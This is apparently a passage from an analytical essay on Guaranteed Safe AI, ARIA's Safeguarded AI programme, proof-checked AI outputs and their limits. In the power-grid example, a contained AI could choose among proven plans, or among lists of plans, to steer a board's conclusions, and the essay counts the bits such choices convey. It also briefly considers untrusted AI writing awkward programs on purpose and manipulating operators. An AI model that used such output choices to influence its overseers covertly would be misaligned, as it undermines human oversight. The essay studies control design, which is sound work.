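The machine-only restriction hardly affects users who want something like a battery controller, which can run for years before an engineer has to read it. Users who want something like a diagnosis lose everything they wanted from the AI, because a diagnosis is useless until somebody reads it. The table sorts tasks by who acts on the AI's output.

| Kind of work | Examples | Who acts on the output | What a proof can cover |
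|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-run work | Balancing a grid, a cryptographic library, a pump's firmware | A machine | How the artifact behaves, relative to the world model |
| Human decisions | Whether to operate on a patient, settle a lawsuit or raise a tax | A person, after reading advice | Usually very little |
| Certified decision support | Which power line to upgrade, where to store vaccines | A person, after reading a recommendation | The recommendation, but not what the person concludes from it |

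Tasks in the same field can differ in whether they fit the restriction. In medicine, an insulin pump can run an AI's output without anyone reading it, but a surgeon has to read the output to use it in a decision. On the power grid, a machine can carry out an order to charge a battery for the next minute, but a plan for new transmission lines goes to a committee.

Ammann's revised thesis lists 39 possible applications of AI with formal guarantees. Twenty-two of them are software, hardware or controllers, which machines run. The other 17 are decision support, scientific modelling and data integration. Some of those, such as tuning a phone network, might not need a human reader, but an epidemic model is mainly for people to look at. The count doesn't measure how valuable the tasks are. ARIA also chose them because they suit formal methods, so the share of machine-run work in the whole economy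 is probably lower.

The restriction gives companies a reason to automate the decisions where human judgement matters most, because a human decision becomes machine-run once the machine is allowed to make it. For example, the town below the dam could wire its sirens to the checker, so that they sound whenever the AI delivers no proof by the deadline. This would satisfy the restriction because nobody would read any advice, but people would be unable to overrule the sirens.

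### Recommendations with a proof attached

Certified decision support looks like a good compromise. Both versions of the ARIA thesis include it, and Dalrymple was willing to accept either a decision-support tool or an autonomous controller as the programme's final demonstration.

Suppose a regional grid runs short of power on winter evenings. The engineers ask for a plan that costs less than £20 million and meets demand in every winter the world model allows. Twelve plans meet both requirements. The AI recommends one of them, a second battery in the north of the region, and attaches a valid proof that it meets them.

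The board reads and approves the recommendation. It also notices that the plan doesn't use an old power line in the south, concludes that the line is no longer needed, and cancels its maintenance. The proof covered demand and cost with the line in working order, but not what the board would infer from the plan. The AI could have picked one of the 11 other plans, which wouldn't have led the board to this conclusion. With 12 plans and the option to refuse, the AI had about 3.7 bits of choice.

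Asking the AI to show the board every acceptable plan lets it send more information through its choice of output, unless it must also prove that the list is complete. If there are 12 acceptable plans and the AI may leave some out, it can submit any of 2^12 lists, and its choice of list can convey 12 bits.

The board could also approve any plan that comes with a valid proof, but then its review adds nothing, and the company might as well send the plan straight to the contractors. If the board uses its own judgement, it will want to know why the AI prefers the north, and a useful answer is prose. So decision support tends to become either machine-run work with an unnecessary human approval or ordinary advice accompanied by a proof.

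Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose a more disciplined version called proof-carrying output. A named authority, such as a tax office, publishes a rule φ that a computer can always evaluate. For signed inputs x and an AI's output y, the output complies exactly when

φ(x, y) = 1

A person or company who wants to use the output goes through four steps:

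1. The AI returns an answer with a machine-checkable proof.
2. Independent validators confirm that the inputs lead to this answer under the published rules.
3. The user records a cryptographic commitment to the query, rules, answer, validator version, time and proof in a ledger that nobody can edit. This works like a dated, sealed envelope.
4. The user acts on the answer, and opens the envelope only if an auditor asks.

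Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax computation, self-driving vehicles and recommendations. Tax computation is close to ideal when the rules allow only one correct amount for a given set of documents. Advice on how to owe less tax would be quite different, because there are many legal ways to arrange one's affairs.

Keeping the proof sealed until an audit fits the machine-only restriction, since only machines read it in normal use. But the user still reads the answer and acts on it. The ledger is valuable because it helps a court establish later what the user relied on, but it does not control what the answer leads the user to believe. The proposal also does not cover false inputs, mistakes in the published rules, or free-form prose such as a covering note about the alarm on rack seven.

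### Safe programs that a rulebook leaves out

Even in machine-run work, a gatekeeper has to turn away some safe programs. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proved this for a gatekeeper that must back every approval with evidence. A rulebook R approves a program p exactly when

there is a certificate c such that V(R, p, c) = 1

Here V is a checker that always finishes. Finding a certificate may take forever, but checking one may not.

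No rulebook can have a certificate for every safe program and for no unsafe one. Under the rule "never open the safe", for example, a program that runs a calculation and then opens the safe counts as safe exactly when the calculation runs forever. With such a rulebook, we could find out whether any calculation ends by running it while trying out certificates for its program one by one. Eventually either the calculation would end or a certificate would turn up. That would solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can.

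Some of these programs look ordinary. One of Pérez-Acle's examples checks the even numbers from 4 up and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program will never open the safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, but nobody has proved the conjecture since it was posed in the eighteenth century.

The theorem needs three assumptions. The programs can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory. The rule depends only on what a program visibly does. A machine can check the evidence for every approval. If programs are limited to T steps, a checker can get every case right by running each program for T steps, but no checker that is always right can be much faster on every program. The counterexample is a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker concluded.

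This doesn't weaken the restriction much, because a company only needs its gatekeeper to approve a good controller, not every safe one. Pérez-Acle similarly argues that a checkable list is enough if it contains everything the gatekeeper must accept and nothing it must refuse. For the battery, "the standard formula with a gain from 0.125 to 1.875" is such a list. The formula has no loops, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

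Awkward programs also seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and set aside those whose status the software couldn't determine. About 1.6 percent of the programs were unsafe, and a 128-step test run caught them all. An untrusted AI might well write awkward programs on purpose, but it would gain little, because a program without a certificate doesn't run.

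Confidentiality is harder to certify than safety. Pérez-Acle defines a program as confidential if it publishes the same thing whichever of two secrets it receives, which is a form of noninterference. No rulebook can confirm either all the programs that comply or all those that leak. Among 483,641 very short programs, reliable methods certified 98.2 percent as safe, but of the programs whose status is known, they certified only 42.6 percent as confidential. A company that wants proof that a program leaks nothing should therefore expect to reject far more harmless programs than one that only wants proof that it is safe.

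The theorem doesn't measure how much useful work a gatekeeper loses, but an example in Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* illustrates the loss. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, Ammann would compare each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This check is much easier than simulating a human body but, as she says, it would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

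### The dispute over usefulness

One commenter on Ammann's post challenges her approach on AI systems that can exploit human psychology. The commenter suspects it can handle these systems only by limiting them to tasks where people can verify that a solution is correct and unique, and if so, wants an estimate of how much economically valuable work is left.

Nobody in the thread seems to have estimated what share of useful work fits the restriction. Omohundro claims that formal problems and proven solutions can cover anything people want solved, which amounts to 100 percent. Yudkowsky's character Bob, who called a proof-only oracle useless, would put the share close to zero.

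Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. He also accused its advocates of changing the subject. They argue that it is feasible by talking about closed, well-understood domains, but they argue that it is important because current and near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees, and people mostly use that AI outside those domains. He conceded that different advocates often make the two arguments, but I think the complaint is fair to the literature as a whole.

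A reply in the thread said it was unfair to call the proposal "vaporware" less than a year after *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* appeared. The criticism has since become hard to defend for software, because Sun and colleagues had an AI verify a cryptographic library that people use every day. It is still partly fair for power grids and other physical systems, because nobody has shown anything comparable in operation there.

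Hatfield-Dodds raises two further objections in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He welcomes AI-written verified software, but he doubts that explicit programs can beat machine learning at what it does best, so he expects that some valuable work will still need another kind of safety. He also thinks somebody will turn such a tool into an agent by asking it for the best next action, as a series of commands for a robot, and putting the request in a loop.

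A gatekeeper in front of the robot would answer the second objection, as long as somebody has specified what the robot may do. Omohundro gives a similar reply, proposing to keep machine learning but place a proof check between it and the machines it controls. The first objection seems stronger to me, because a proof check doesn't make an unprovable task provable.

Ammann's main answer is that many narrow applications can together have a wide reach, because the same workflow can produce all of them. She mentions verified chips, bug-free software, and safer power and water supplies. This works for tasks that machines run, but more verified controllers would not provide medical advice, so adding applications doesn't fill the gap the commenter asked about.

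She argues more convincingly that these applications matter more than their share of the economy suggests. If verified software protects the grid, a hostile AI or person has fewer ways to cause a disaster. Ammann's thesis provides some evidence that this can work, citing a US defence research programme in which verified components withstood sustained test attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Hatfield-Dodds agrees that better software security would be great, but says it isn't really an AI safety agenda. Another commenter disagrees, arguing that weak security lets governments steal powerful AI models.

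### What ARIA needed, and what it did next

Version 1 of the ARIA thesis did put a number on how much useful work would be enough. Dalrymple hoped that rival countries and companies would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, until the world could defend itself against rogue AI. He thought such an agreement could be stable under two conditions:

- The world reaches that point in less than 15 years.
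- Along the way, the guaranteed systems deliver more than 5 percent of the value that unconstrained AI could have delivered.

A calculation much simpler than his shows how the conditions work together. Suppose unconstrained AI would earn one unit of profit a year for 100 years, but using it immediately carries a probability c of a catastrophe that wipes out everything. The expected profit is 100(1 − c). If everyone instead waits 15 years at 5 percent and then uses AI safely, the profit is

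0.05 × 15 + 85 = 85.75

If the guaranteed systems deliver a twentieth of the value, waiting is better when the risk, c, is above 14.25 percent. If they delivered half the value, waiting would be better at any risk above 7.5 percent. Waiting is therefore better at lower levels of risk when more useful work fits within the guarantees.

Dalrymple's 5 percent could include decision support. Under the machine-only restriction, machine-run work would have to reach it alone.

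ARIA never tested whether it could. In November 2025 it cancelled the programme's machine-learning area, which was to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI was improving faster than he had expected, and that many of the capabilities the organisation would have developed now seemed likely to arrive "by default". ARIA redirected the £18 million to tools for modelling and verification.

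ARIA then dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications such as energy grids, but let first-round teams finish their work. It turned to cybersecurity, and its programme page now lists eight projects in that area, worth £22 million in total. ARIA now thinks a timely international consensus is less likely, so the programme aims to make society more resilient instead.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work because it expected others to produce the same capabilities anyway, not because an experiment had failed. If anything, that expectation makes verified artifacts more feasible. But ARIA lost confidence in the agreement that the 5 percent was supposed to bring about, in which rivals would accept restrictions together. A company that adopts the restrictions alone has no such promise from its competitors.

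The move to cybersecurity also brings the programme closer to work that fits the restriction, because a machine can run a verified firewall without anyone having to take advice from an AI. But the original question of how valuable AI-run grids and supply chains would be remains open.

### Users who go elsewhere

Version 1 was meant to disprove, among other doubts, the idea that the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead. The physical applications were supposed to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. When ARIA dropped the applications, it said events had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

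A company rule against AI advice has a serious problem, because operators can still use public chatbots on their phones. An operator who wants to know why the battery charges at four in the morning can photograph the charging log and ask one. The chatbot will answer, perhaps wrongly, without having seen the specification or the controller.

How much this matters depends on how much more capable the company's contained AI is than public chatbots. If it is far more capable, the operator gets her advice from the weaker system, which is roughly what Dalrymple's two tiers were meant to achieve. If public chatbots are just as capable, the restriction hardly protects her from manipulation, although it still keeps unverified code off the battery. Commercial models out-persuaded the debaters in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

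I know of no measurement of how many people would switch to a chatbot. They should be least tempted in machine-run work, because a chatbot is a poor substitute for a controller, and most tempted when they have medical or legal questions, because the restricted system offers nothing for those. A company could reduce the temptation by providing a weaker assistant of its own, but that would let advice back in.

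Governments could also try to restrict the public systems. Omohundro notes that this would be easier if powerful AI needed enormous data centres, but that small models running on phones may soon be capable enough to cause harm. He therefore wants to protect the infrastructure itself. That works for the battery, because its computer can reject any controller without a certificate, but there is nowhere similar to put a checker between the operator and her phone.
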